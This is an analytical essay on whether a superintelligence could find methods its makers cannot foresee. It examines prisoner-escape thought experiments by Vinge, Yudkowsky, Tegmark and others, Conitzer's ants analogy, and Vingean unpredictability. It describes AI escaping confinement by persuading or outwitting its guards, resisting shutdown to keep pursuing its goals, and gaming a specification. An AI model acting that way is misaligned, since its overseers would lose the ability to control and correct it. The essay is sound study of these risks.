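# Could a Superintelligence Find Methods Its Creators Cannot Foresee?

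## The argument and its terms

Writers on advanced artificial intelligence often claim that a machine far more intelligent than people might reach its goals in ways its makers never thought of. This matters for planning because planners usually begin by listing what the system could do and how they would respond to each possibility. If the claim is right, even a long and careful list can leave out what the system ends up doing. Writers often illustrate the point with a story in which small children hold an adult prisoner and the adult escapes in a way the children could not have imagined.

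A *superintelligence* is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one. This definition is close to that of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which, as Wikipedia quotes it, requires superiority "in virtually all domains of interest", so a program that only plays superb chess does not qualify. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard. It requires a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. This compares the machine with something like an entire research field, so adding more human planners would not close the gap. The paper also stresses that such a system need not be omnipotent and might, for instance, be unable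 to cure ageing.

A *method* is a course of action that reaches a goal, together with the facts that make it work. The definition includes the facts because if two people look at the same drawing of a machine and only one knows the facts that make it work, only that person has a method.

How much a better mind gains depends on the domain it works in. A *rich domain* is a field of action too large or too poorly understood for people to search all its options. The reference entry *Rich domain* gives two conditions for richness. The possible strategies must be too many and too irregular for human minds to find all the best ones, and people must know too little about the domain to easily rule out a given result. Chess on an idealised board, where the rules hold like laws of physics and nothing exists beyond the sixty-four squares, meets the first condition but only partly meets the second. Nobody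 can search all the games, but anyone who knows the rules can prove that a lone king never gives checkmate. Richness is a matter of degree, and the entry ranks domains from idealised tic-tac-toe through chess and Go up to the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole.

According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a domain is rich if more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. Arbital is a reference site where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked out much of this vocabulary. A domain can have a huge number of options without being rich. For example, guessing a random fifty-digit number fails the test if every wrong guess gets the same answer, "no". One guess gives no help with the next, so a more intelligent guesser does no better.

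### The steps

With these terms the argument takes four steps:

1. A superintelligence is much better than people at finding actions that work.
2. The world contains working methods that people do not know.
3. A much better searcher will find some of them.
4. So a list of the methods people can think of does not bound what a superintelligence can do.

Step 1 follows almost directly from the definition, since finding actions that work is a mental task. Whether such a mind is possible is a separate question.

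Step 2 is a claim about the world, and most of the support for it is historical. Arbital gives the example of people in the 10th century trying to set an upper limit on 20th-century technology using only what they understood. Their estimate would have been far too low. A companion entry, *Strong uncontainability*, argues by induction that because earlier generations did not know the true laws of the universe, we have little reason to think ours is the first that does.

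The same entry also gives two reasons for caution. The first is that human knowledge is thorough in some areas. Chemists have measured the rules of chemical reactions very precisely and know the molecular dynamics behind them, so we can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. The second is that if undiscovered physics allowed something as powerful as faster-than-light travel, it would be harder to explain why nobody from elsewhere in the universe has turned up. The second reason is weak evidence, as the entry acknowledges. The lead example is much stronger, and it means that step 2 has to be argued separately for each domain. The case is good for human psychology, where people keep discovering unexpected effects, but poor for chemistry with ordinary reagents.

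Step 3 requires a rich domain. In the number-guessing case, an unknown method exists (saying the right number), but a better searcher still does not find it. Yudkowsky takes for granted that the real world is not like that. "A powerful AI searches parts of the option space we don't", he writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe.

The conclusion in step 4 is modest. It removes a guarantee, but it does not give a probability or establish that an unknown method exists for any particular goal. There are almost certainly methods we have not thought of, but there may be none for a given goal, and there is none for the lead. People on both sides conflate these two claims, and much of the disagreement is about whether an unknown method exists for a specific goal.

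### Three forms of the claim

People who say that a superintelligence would surprise us can mean three things, and the three need very different amounts of evidence.

The weakest form is an *unpredicted choice*, where we know the available options but not which one the agent will take. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can list the legal moves in a position. It is much harder to predict which move Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, would make, because a person who could do so every time could play as well as Deep Blue. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is referring to this form when he defines the unpredictability of AI as our inability to predict precisely and consistently what a system will do.

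Surprising behaviour is poor evidence of superior ability, because a program that is worse than people overall can still surprise them by searching part of a domain that human minds handle badly. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* suggests interpreting most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour this way.

An *unlisted method* is an option that we have not thought of but could understand if told. Suppose an 11th-century householder wants a cooler house and has considered only shade and thick walls. A neighbour proposes carrying cold water from the river and running it over surfaces indoors. The householder had not thought of this, but sees at once why it would work.

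People have some protection even against methods they did not list, because checking a plan can be far easier than finding it. Finding the two primes whose product is a given 200-digit number takes a great deal of computing, but multiplying them to check the answer takes almost none. If an AI's plans were like that, people could still judge them in advance, however different they were from the methods on the list. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that most would not be, because any plan powerful enough to be worth asking for relies on facts people did not have and affects a world they only partly understand. Both positions have some merit. Multiplying the primes confirms the answer but does not show what else the machine did along the way, which matters more for a plan for acting in the world because it has side effects that a factorisation mostly lacks.

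The strongest form is an *unrecognisable method*: shown the plan in advance, we still could not see that it would work. Yudkowsky's example is the air conditioner. Hand the same householder an accurate sketch of one, without running the machine or explaining it, and the sketch is a drawing of some pipes in a box. The householder does not know how pressure relates to temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor, and so has no reason to expect cold air. Even a person who hit on the exact blueprint by luck would not expect it to cool a room. (The century varies in the telling. It is the 10th in *Strong uncontainability*, the 11th on Arbital and the 13th in *AGI Ruin*, and nothing hangs on it.)

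Methods of this kind would make planning harder than methods people had merely failed to list, because people could no longer tell what a proposal could achieve by reviewing it. Arbital adds that people might then be unable to set any low upper limit on the agent's success.

The air conditioner example does show that a method can be unrecognisable to a group of people, given what they know. It shows less about intelligence, because the householder had the same kind of brain as the engineers who later built air conditioners and lacked only several centuries of other people's experiments. A superintelligence would also have to get its extra facts from somewhere, and the example leaves open how far thinking alone would take it. The householder would also be convinced within minutes of seeing the machine run, and could then be given an explanation. *Strong uncontainability* lists as an open question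 whether there are methods that nobody could explain to us even afterwards, as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

Yudkowsky expects unrecognisable methods most of all where the target is a human mind, and cites optical illusions, hypnosis and the afterimages of bright lights. These are good evidence that the mind has workings its owner does not know about, but much weaker evidence that those workings offer anyone a strong form of control. An illusion can make a line look longer than it is without controlling what the viewer does.

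None of the three forms gives a superintelligence an advantage at tic-tac-toe. An opponent might fail to guess whether it would open in a corner or in the centre, but the guess would not matter, because a competent player always gets at least a draw. The game has only nine squares and people can search it completely, so it contains no unlisted methods and none that they would fail to recognise. An agent can therefore be called unforeseeable only to certain people in a certain domain.

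The boundary holds only for the idealised game of tic-tac-toe. In a real room, one player might distract the other or offer a bribe. Arbital cautions that every game and every computer sits inside the real world, so a domain that looks tiny on paper may not be tiny in practice. The caution is fair, but it concerns what a player can do outside the game, which does not improve anyone's play within it.

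### Unforeseen aims, abilities and methods

An AI can surprise its makers by what it tries to do, what it can do, or how it does it. Only the third kind of surprise is directly relevant to the argument, but people discussing AI risk often don't distinguish it from the other two.

Yudkowsky's usual example of an *unforeseen aim* is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but it produced creatures who want other things and use contraception. Human evolution also illustrates an *unforeseen ability*, since selection among hominids who never left the ground eventually produced people who landed on the Moon. These are analogies, because evolution is not a maker and foresees nothing, but they show what an optimising process can produce when nobody has specified the inner workings of the result. The AI-designed algorithms for multiplying matrices, which Genewein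 and colleagues mention among recent achievements, are an example of an *unforeseen method*. The engineers chose the aim of faster multiplication and built the system in the hope that it had the ability, but they could not have written down the algorithms beforehand.

The distinction between goals and methods affects what counts as evidence. An AI that pursues the wrong goal by obvious means is worrying, but it isn't evidence that an AI can find methods its creators cannot foresee. An AI that reaches its goal in a surprising way would support that claim, even if the goal is the intended one and there is no cause for worry.

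### What the argument leaves out

The four steps don't cover what the agent wants or what it can reach. Concluding that the agent is dangerous would also require showing that it wants to act against its makers and has enough access to do so.

In a 2006 essay, Yudkowsky, who thinks the danger is extreme, gave the name *Giant cheesecake fallacy* to the error of concluding that an AI will do something because it could, without considering its motive. In his example, someone reasons that the size of cheesecake one can bake depends on intelligence, that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes as big as cities, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* applies the point to both fears and hopes about AI. "AI could wipe out humanity, so we should not build it" and "AI could develop medicines that save millions, so we should" both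 rest on the unsupported assumption that the AI would decide to do these things.

Careful versions of the argument that superintelligence is dangerous treat motive as a separate premise. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, Betz (2017) reconstructs Bostrom's reasoning with one premise that a superintelligence would have the means to control any resource on earth. Another premise, the orthogonality thesis, is that cognitive ability is largely independent of goals, so great ability guarantees neither good aims nor bad ones. Holden Karnofsky also separates ability from motive in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, which argues that AI could defeat humanity "if (for whatever reason) it were pointed toward that goal".

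Some writers think an AI would develop a motive to resist its operators without anyone putting it there. An agent that knows it runs on a computer with an off-switch, and that plans across many domains, can work out that being switched off would prevent it from finishing its task. Arbital treats this as a reason why an agent with harmless goals might resist its operators. That may be right, but it is an argument about the agent's aims, and it doesn't depend on whether the agent can find methods its creators did not foresee. Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats the difficulty of giving AI the right aims and whether a hostile AI would succeed as separate open questions.

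Researchers who assess the risk of losing control of AI make a similar division, between capabilities and propensities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "propensities" to cover how often, and why, systems use the capabilities that could undermine control. It judged in August 2026 that evidence for such capabilities was growing, but that the capabilities were still insufficient for a loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) complains that many evaluations report performance figures without connecting them to the risk of losing control.

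Any method requires access to something the AI can act on, such as money, a laboratory or a person who will follow instructions, but access gets less attention than motive. In Arbital's boldest illustrations, the AI has access from the start. The one that swallows the stock market in a month begins with $1,000, and the one that defeats the world's combined military forces begins with a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that far less would do, and that being able to produce "outputs that humans look at" is probably enough. He may be right, but his claim assumes that there are ways of influencing readers that they do not know of, so anyone who doubts the general claim about unforeseen methods has the same grounds for doubting this one. An AI also does not always have to win its access. The Singapore Consensus allows for people losing control because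 they deliberately released highly agentic systems, which would need no unforeseen method to get out.

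## Thought experiments about a clever prisoner

Most people first encounter the argument as a story about a prisoner who is cleverer than the guards. Since 1993, writers have told at least six versions, with guards who range from slow thinkers and aliens to mice and small children. Each version gives the prisoner a different advantage, such as thinking faster or knowing more, and the advantage affects which conclusion the story supports.

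### A fast mind and a better one

The earliest of the six comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) responds to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and still examine and use their results safely. In Vinge's story, your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do, have confined you to your house with only limited data access to the outside. Vinge has "little doubt" that over a period of years, as you experience time, you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

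A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the masters does a year of thinking in about half a minute. If the masters sleep for eight hours before answering a proposal, the prisoner has roughly nine centuries to prepare for their answer.

Vinge replaced "helpful advice" with "a way to escape" in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version of the paper. The original wording is more interesting for a question about foresight because masters who follow helpful advice have read the plan and approved it, so they must have failed to see what else it would do. A prisoner who finds a way to escape may act while nobody is looking.

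Vinge called a mind like this prisoner's *weakly superhuman*, meaning a human-equivalent mind running faster. A *strongly superhuman* mind would be better in some deeper way. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asks whether a dog that thought enormously faster would gain even one human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living." He expects it would not, and he is surely right. The dog would have many more of the thoughts that dogs have, but none about prime numbers. If a search never produces a certain kind of idea, running it for longer does not help, so speed alone may not yield new kinds of method.

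Unlike the dog, a person with a thousand years to spare can keep notes, build on them and end up with mathematics that did not exist at the start. But inventing the air conditioner also took centuries of experiments, and thinking faster doesn't speed up experiments. Vinge's prisoner would wait what felt like nearly six years for a kettle that boils in three minutes.

In the original paper, Vinge wrote that we might see something different if someone had "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up, an aside he dropped from the later version. A dog can't rewire itself, but a fast mind with human abilities could study how minds work and design a better one. Vinge expected something like this, writing that superhuman intelligence would probably create still more intelligent entities, each on a shorter timescale. If he was right, a machine that began with only an advantage in speed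 might come to think better as well as faster.

Vinge thought strong superhumanity was a better guide to what was coming than the fast prisoner, and he complained that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak model. But he found it hard to describe strong superhumanity, and the dog was his only illustration of it. He suggested that such minds might copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate at rates far beyond speech, but he didn't name any method they might find.

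### A civilisation studying its guards

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* replaces the single prisoner with a whole civilisation, on a version of Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our scale. One day stars around the galaxy begin to brighten and dim, timed so that the changes reach Earth one second apart. After about seven weeks, when 4,194,304 bits have arrived, the flickering stops for ten years.

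Scientists work out that the bits form a picture of objects in an unfamiliar kind of space. To avoid fooling themselves, they give bright students only the first 32 rows of the picture and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and each one corrects or confirms the physics. People take millennia to realise that some of the objects are creatures, and that these creatures are not very bright and are trying to teach them the word "rock". People also become fairly sure that their own universe is a simulation running on a computer in the creatures' world. They eventually gain control of events in that world without the creatures suspecting anything. From the start of the conversation, this takes three days for the creatures and half a billion years for the people.

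Those figures make the prisoners about sixty billion times faster than their guards, which is sixty thousand times the ratio in Vinge's story. Yudkowsky's prisoners are also numerous and organised, so they are less like one clever person than like the research field to which Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence. But unlike the prisoner in every other version, they start out knowing nothing about their guards, and for a long time they don't know that they have any.

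Of the six, this story therefore gives the most careful account of where a prisoner's knowledge would come from. But Yudkowsky chose what the stars would encode and had the people decode it correctly, so the story can't show that a real mind could learn so much from so little. His accompanying claim that a superintelligence could guess at deep physics from a few frames of video needs support from outside the story.

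Thinking alone is not enough for his civilisation either, because it depends on its guards for access and for many of its facts. People wait about a million years until the creatures guarding them explain how to send a reply, and without that channel they could have done nothing in the creatures' world. They then learn a great deal from the creatures' physics papers, drawing more from the experiments than the experimenters had.

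### Mice, children and candy

The later versions are shorter and written for a general audience. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), the documentary filmmaker James Barrat describes an AI a thousand times more intelligent than any human, whose makers have disconnected it from every network. He then asks the reader to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice "you could communicate with".

Barrat makes the guards mice but gives them such human lives that he removes most of the gap between prisoner and guards that the change of species should have widened. His mice have money, landfills and a rival nation of cats, and the cleverest of them worry about nanotechnology. The prisoner bargains with them as one would with people. Barrat recognises this problem, warning that when we role-play with an AI as if it were a person we put ourselves "at a huge disadvantage", and that any behaviour we can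 suggest for it is potentially as true as any other. If that were literally so, he could not predict that the AI would try to leave. He bases that prediction on a separate theory, which holds that almost any goal gives a self-aware AI reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

The fullest version is in *Life 3.0* (2017), where the physicist Max Tegmark tells a story about an AI called Prometheus and the Omegas, the team that controls it. To explain how Prometheus might see its position, he supposes that a disease has killed everyone on Earth over the age of five except you. A group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and given you the task of helping humanity flourish. You share their goal, but they make the work very slow. They won't let you out to show them how to plant food, so you have to teach them to read and then write instructions. They won't bring you power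 tools, because they don't understand them well enough to be sure you couldn't use them to escape. Tegmark bets that you would try to break out, simply because you could help the children better from outside.

He then suggests a few ways of doing it, such as asking for a fishing rod to teach the children to fish, then using it to lift the keys away from a sleeping guard. He writes that the jailers "haven't anticipated or guarded against" any of these, and that a superintelligent machine might likewise use a method that "they (or we) can't currently imagine".

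Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, gave the shortest version. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (Winter 2018) quotes him comparing the AI's situation to "waking up in a prison built by a bunch of blind 5-year-olds". Tallinn's children are blind and built the prison themselves, whereas Tegmark's story leaves open whether the children built the cell. His point was that a smart enough AI might understand its constraints better than the people who designed them. The blindness adds a problem unrelated to age or intelligence, because even a brilliant builder will leave gaps in walls they can't see.

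Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, used even younger children in his comparison at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Egan's CNN report, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, paraphrases his warning that AI might come to control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy. The adult in his scenario is an employee rather than a prisoner. Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* quotes him asking the audience to imagine being in charge of a playground of three-year-olds, "and you worked for them".

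Hinton's version is probably the closest to how people use AI now, since most treat it as an assistant. It is also the weakest illustration of unforeseen methods. A three-year-old knows what candy is and may have taken a bribe before. The child could have listed bribery as a way for the adult to get control, but it works anyway because the child is bad at refusing candy.

### The premises one by one

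In all six stories, the reader takes the cleverer side's point of view, usually from inside the cell. This makes the stories easy to follow, but it also means that a human being can imagine every escape the reader pictures. For example, a five-year-old who had never thought of using a fishing rod would understand the method immediately on seeing the rod, the bars and the keys, so it is unlisted but not unrecognisable. The example supports the claim that less able guards overlook options they could understand, but not the claim that some methods would make no sense to any person, since a reader would have to make sense of such a method to picture it.

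Much therefore depends on Tegmark's parenthesis, "(or we)". The children's failure to think of the fishing rod shows that jailers can miss things, but not that readers of the book would miss things too, unless one already accepts that the machine is to adults as adults are to children. Tegmark doesn't really need the stronger claim for his plot. He says that Prometheus would very likely get out because ordinary readers can already spot several glaring flaws in the Omegas' security. He also says that such scenarios mainly show we are "pretty clueless about what will and won't happen".

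A reader would have to play the guard to be in the position the argument describes, and would have little to picture, because the guard sees an outcome and never learns how it came about. Yudkowsky did put people in the guard's place in the role-played "AI box" conversations he began in 2002. He told Popular Science that three of five let him out, but the transcripts are unpublished and both players were human.

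Casting a person as the AI also hides how different the AI might be from a person. Hinton, whose own analogy uses adults in a playground, now says that people are creating "alien beings" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). An alien mind might find methods that no human prisoner would consider, but it might also overlook some that any adult would try, so its strangeness alone doesn't favour either side of the argument.

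The adult among the kindergartners knows how locks work, speaks the children's language and remembers being five. Most of this knowledge comes from experience, not intelligence. A brilliant adult who had grown up alone in the cell would probably be worse at escaping than an average one who had raised children.

This premise partly holds for an AI. Barrat's machine takes in a vast amount of human knowledge before its makers disconnect it, and real systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing. An AI would start out knowing its guards' language and a good deal about locks and people. But it would have learned most of this from its guards, who still know it, whereas the adult learned it in a world the children have never seen. To get ahead, the AI would have to combine known facts in ways people have not, or discover new ones.

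The guards also don't know exactly what the prisoner knows, a handicap the stories leave out. Hinton made this point in an interview with the American television programme *Firing Line*, which appeared in Chinese as 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). He said that engineers write a program that tells a neural network how to learn from data, but they don't really know what the network has learned, though they can find out some of it. This is a little like the blindness in Tallinn's thought experiment, except that these guards can see something and can try to see more.

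Adults are also much bigger than five-year-olds. Tegmark's kindergartners keep the prisoner inside because they fear an adult who might overpower them, and the first escape he mentions is a direct physical one. An AI has no muscles and can use only the equipment people connect to it, so some of the confidence readers feel about the adult's chances does not carry over to the machine.

**Whether the prisoner wants to leave.** A human prisoner's wish to escape needs little explanation, but an AI's wish to escape is an assumption. Tegmark does the most to defend it, since his AI, Prometheus, leaves because it is impatient to help, not because it is resentful. But his defence depends on the goal he gives it. The Omegas have told Prometheus to help humanity flourish as fast as possible, and supervision is slow. An AI whose goal included keeping its makers in charge would work against part of that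 goal by leaving.

Hinton gives a more general reason. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he told the Las Vegas audience any smart AI would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Yet in the same talk he said that a mother being controlled by her baby is the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The mother has many methods that the baby could not foresee, but she doesn't use them to get away, because she cares about the baby. Hinton would like developers to build something similar into AI, although he admits that it isn't clear how. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the problem, because people should not be asked to give up their dignity. Egan reports no objection from her to the observation about mothers, which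 is enough to show that something can have great ability without wanting to escape.

The guards in these stories never improve, but an AI's makers can. Five-year-old guards keep no records, have no experts to call, and can't read until the prisoner teaches them. An AI's makers can read, keep records, and call experts. They can also repeatedly run copies of the AI from the same starting point and watch what each copy does, which no jailer can do with a human prisoner.

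Still, Vinge and Barrat each offer a way to restore the argument. Vinge supposes that the prisoner thinks so fast that it lives through a year while its masters live through half a minute, which leaves them no time to learn anything. He stipulates this millionfold difference, though software already writes and calculates far faster than people do. Barrat raises the stakes instead. He writes that the humans "have to lose just once", and they can't learn from a mistake that can't be undone. Guards can practise on less able prisoners first, but this works only to the extent that the abler prisoner uses similar methods, and the argument gives reason to think that some of its methods will be different.

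Every author assumes from the start that the prisoner can escape. Tallinn's wording builds in this assumption, because readers expect a prison made by blind children to be weak. In real confinement, the quality of the walls doesn't depend only on how clever the guards on duty are, and the records of real prisoners and zoo animals are evidence of how well captives do against good walls.

Tegmark's children are better guards than they seem. They refuse to bring the power tools because they don't understand them, not because they have thought of a particular escape. A rule of refusing what they don't understand can work even against methods they could never have listed. It fails with the fishing rod because they think they understand fishing rods. The rule also denies them most of the help the adult could give, and they plant food late.

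### Ants who give instructions

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that an advanced AI would probably have options "that we humans could not have dreamed of", but that no human can give a direct example of one. Any option a person describes is one that a person has thought of.

Nobody could therefore give a sceptic an example, even if the claim were true. The lack of examples doesn't do much to support the claim, however, because we would also have none if no such options existed. A machine might one day show people an option that had never occurred to them, but once they understood it, it would be hard to prove that they could never have found it themselves.

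Conitzer answers with an analogy in which humans are the superior minds and ants stand in for us. He supposes that the ants have somehow got humans to do what the ants want, as ants understand it, and describes what follows in seven short memoirs by the humans. The problem is now how the ants could have told the humans what to do so that the result was good for ants, rather than how a prisoner might escape.

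In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colonies and rush to spear any anteater that comes near. But they have never studied the world beyond these tasks, so when a disease strikes, they don't know what to do, and the colonies collapse.

The humans in the second memoir have more freedom. They feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater beside a colony, and they organise their lives to get as much of it as possible. They breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, then release them right next to the colonies to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans spear it. This saddens the humans, but on average the arrangement gives them the most satisfaction. If the ants could understand it, they would think it worse than having no humans around.

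This is a case of *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the letter of a task or score in a way that its designers did not intend. The best-known imaginary case is an AI that makes paperclips out of everything it can reach. Conitzer points out that people can foresee that outcome, and would kick themselves afterwards if they hadn't. The ants could not have anticipated the farms, and nobody could explain a farm to them later. The farms are a more extreme kind of unrecognisable method than the air conditioner, because the householder would have felt the cold air and could have learned the rest, while the ants notice only that more anteaters come than before.

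An obvious remedy is to allow only actions that the ants can recognise, but this rules out some helpful actions and may not keep the ants safe. In the fifth memoir, humans living under this rule have identified a fungus that is killing the ants. They may steer an infected ant away from its nest, because ants understand being turned aside, but they may not use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies die. Conitzer also notes that humans who still enjoyed killing anteaters might steer ants towards one in order to spear it at the last moment, a plan the ants would not recognise even though they would recognise each step.

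Other arrangements fail in other ways. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection. In another memoir, the humans may do anything except alter the ant hill, and they fill many planets with laboratories to defend the ants, who have no concept of a planet. In the last, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some of them would like to travel at close to the speed of light, though it isn't clear that the ants have any wishes on the subject. Conitzer finds no completely satisfactory arrangement and suspects that the problem is fundamental.

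The farm is a better illustration than the fishing rod because readers can see why the ants could neither foresee it nor follow an explanation of it. But it has the same limit as the prisoner stories, which is that a human invented it and other humans understand it. The example shows that a method can be beyond the understanding of ants. To apply it to ourselves, we have to assume that an AI would be as far above us as we are above ants.

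Conitzer also considers reasons why this might be false. An AI might turn out to understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. People could then follow its plans with enough effort and help, whereas ants can never follow ours. Conitzer doubts that human intelligence is so close to the upper limit. He takes more seriously the idea that language and culture let people keep extending what they can understand, but he sees no reason to be confident that people could eventually understand everything important.

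His evidence for such a limit is that people still struggle to grasp quantum physics intuitively a century after its discovery. This evidence is fairly weak. Physicists use the theory to make very precise calculations, and engineers rely on it to design lasers and computer chips. They can tell whether a device will work without intuitively understanding why, and a guard or an instructor mostly needs to know whether something will work.

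Conitzer thinks it more realistic that an AI would be vastly superior to people in some respects and inferior in others. It might, for instance, be faster than people or better at engineering but unable to develop a truly new scientific theory. Such an AI would be close to Vinge's fast mind, and it could be just as dangerous as one that is far superior to us in everything. It could defeat its makers even if they would understand every option it had once someone explained it to them.

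## Predicting the outcome without knowing the method

People often predict that someone will succeed without knowing how. A casual chess player who faces a strong program can be almost certain of losing without knowing what the program will play next. Writers who expect a superintelligence to get its way rely on predictions of this kind, because nobody can describe the options that only a superintelligence would think of. Their conclusion is justified only if such predictions are sound in this case, so we need to know when they are sound.

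### Vinge's principle

Vinge came to the subject through his fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection that he never wrote the "important" sequel to one of his early stories, which would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried to write something similar, the editor John Campbell replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author who could work out what a far more intelligent character would do in every situation would already have to be that intelligent.

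According to *Vinge's principle*, if you could predict every move of a better player, you could play as well as that player. For example, suppose you could predict, without a computer, which move Deep Blue would make in any chess position. You could then play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. Since you don't play that well, there must be positions in which you can't predict its move.

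The principle is about predicting every move, so it still allows many correct predictions. Anyone can predict the program's move when it has only one legal move, and even a beginner can guess that it will recapture a queen. But someone who played by guessing the program's moves, and guessed nine in ten correctly, would still go wrong about four times in a forty-move game, and four bad moves are more than enough to lose to a strong opponent. The predictions will tend to fail at the moves that make the program the stronger player.

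Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play, and to people predicting without a machine's help. A reader commenting on the page objects that a person could in principle do all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second without rest would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work. The reader concludes that the principle holds for such programs only under a time limit. This seems right, but in practice there is nearly always a time limit, because a prediction that arrives years after the move is no use to an opponent.

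Help from machines is a more important exception. Someone with a second copy of a chess program can often find out what the first will do by running the second on the same position. Developers can predict an AI this way only if they can give each copy the same inputs, which is hard when the AI's next input depends on how people and markets react to its last action.

### Vingean uncertainty

Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves, but they knew how it chose them because they had written the criterion. They expected the program to steer the game towards positions it could win. *Vingean uncertainty* means being surer of the result a capable agent will reach than of the steps it will take. According to Arbital, as the agent improves, we become less confident about its next action and more confident about the outcome.

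It seems paradoxical that you can be sure of the result of a chess game while being unsure of each move, because the game consists only of its moves. Arbital explains this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the move is the same for both opponents, on this turn and every later one, yet you would much rather play RandomBlue. Your forecast evidently leaves out your belief that Deep Blue compares the moves and plays the one it rates most likely to win.

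The difference is clearest when a move surprises you. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, it rated that move above the ones you thought better, so the move is probably stronger than you realised and your chances are worse than you supposed. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably blundered. A surprising action is therefore evidence of a good plan only to the extent that you already have reason to trust the agent's ability.

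Knowing the rules doesn't remove the uncertainty. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. They point out that the rules of chess determine what follows from every position, but neither humans nor Stockfish can work out all the consequences. A better player knows more of them than you do, so when that player makes a move that surprises you, you learn something new about the game even though you already knew its rules.

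Even people who can't tell good chess moves from bad can test their belief that one player is better than another. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines the world champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. As a weak player, Yudkowsky would guess that either man's next move will be the one that looks best to him. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only the probability he gives to the final result, and a match can prove him wrong. He also gives the everyday example of a friend driving him through an unfamiliar city, where he can't predict any of the turns but is confident that they will reach the airport.

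Readers of the essay replied that such predictions are less remarkable than Yudkowsky made them sound. One pointed out that if a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The temperature stays steady because the heating responds to whatever changes it. This also explains the driver and the chess player well. We should expect such predictions to fail when the system can't offset a change, as when a boiler is too small to keep a room at 20°C in January.

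None of these examples contains an unlisted method, since a chess player can list every legal move and a passenger knows that a car can turn left or right. But if you are sure that an agent will reach its goal, and you have checked that every method on your list would fail, you have to expect a method that isn't on the list. Someone else could start from the same list and conclude that the agent probably won't reach its goal, because every known method fails. Both arguments are valid, and the choice between them depends on whether you have better grounds for trusting the agent's ability or the completeness of the list. Most people would trust a locksmith to open a locked door even if every method they could think of would fail, but they should trust the list when a brilliant chemist sets out to turn lead into gold using ordinary reagents.

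### A proof that covers less than it seems to

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns Vinge's principle into a general proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict its specific actions, even if they know its final goals.

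The argument establishes only that a person would fail to predict at least one of a superintelligence's decisions. It doesn't establish which decisions the person would miss, how many there would be, or whether any of them would matter. The conclusion would be true even if the superintelligence surprised us only in its choice of chess openings.

The proof also depends on what "smarter" means. If it means better at most tasks, a person could still match all of a superintelligence's decisions in some small domain without contradiction, as a competent player can at tic-tac-toe. Yampolskiy seems to accept this gap. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of impossibility theorems, lists the result as proved but not rigorous, with the query "definition of superhuman?" beside it. It lists a separate theorem on the unpredictability of rational agents as proved, without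 any such reservation. Defining a superintelligence as an agent that makes better decisions than any unaided person in a given domain and a given time would repair the first proof, but mostly because that definition already contains the conclusion.

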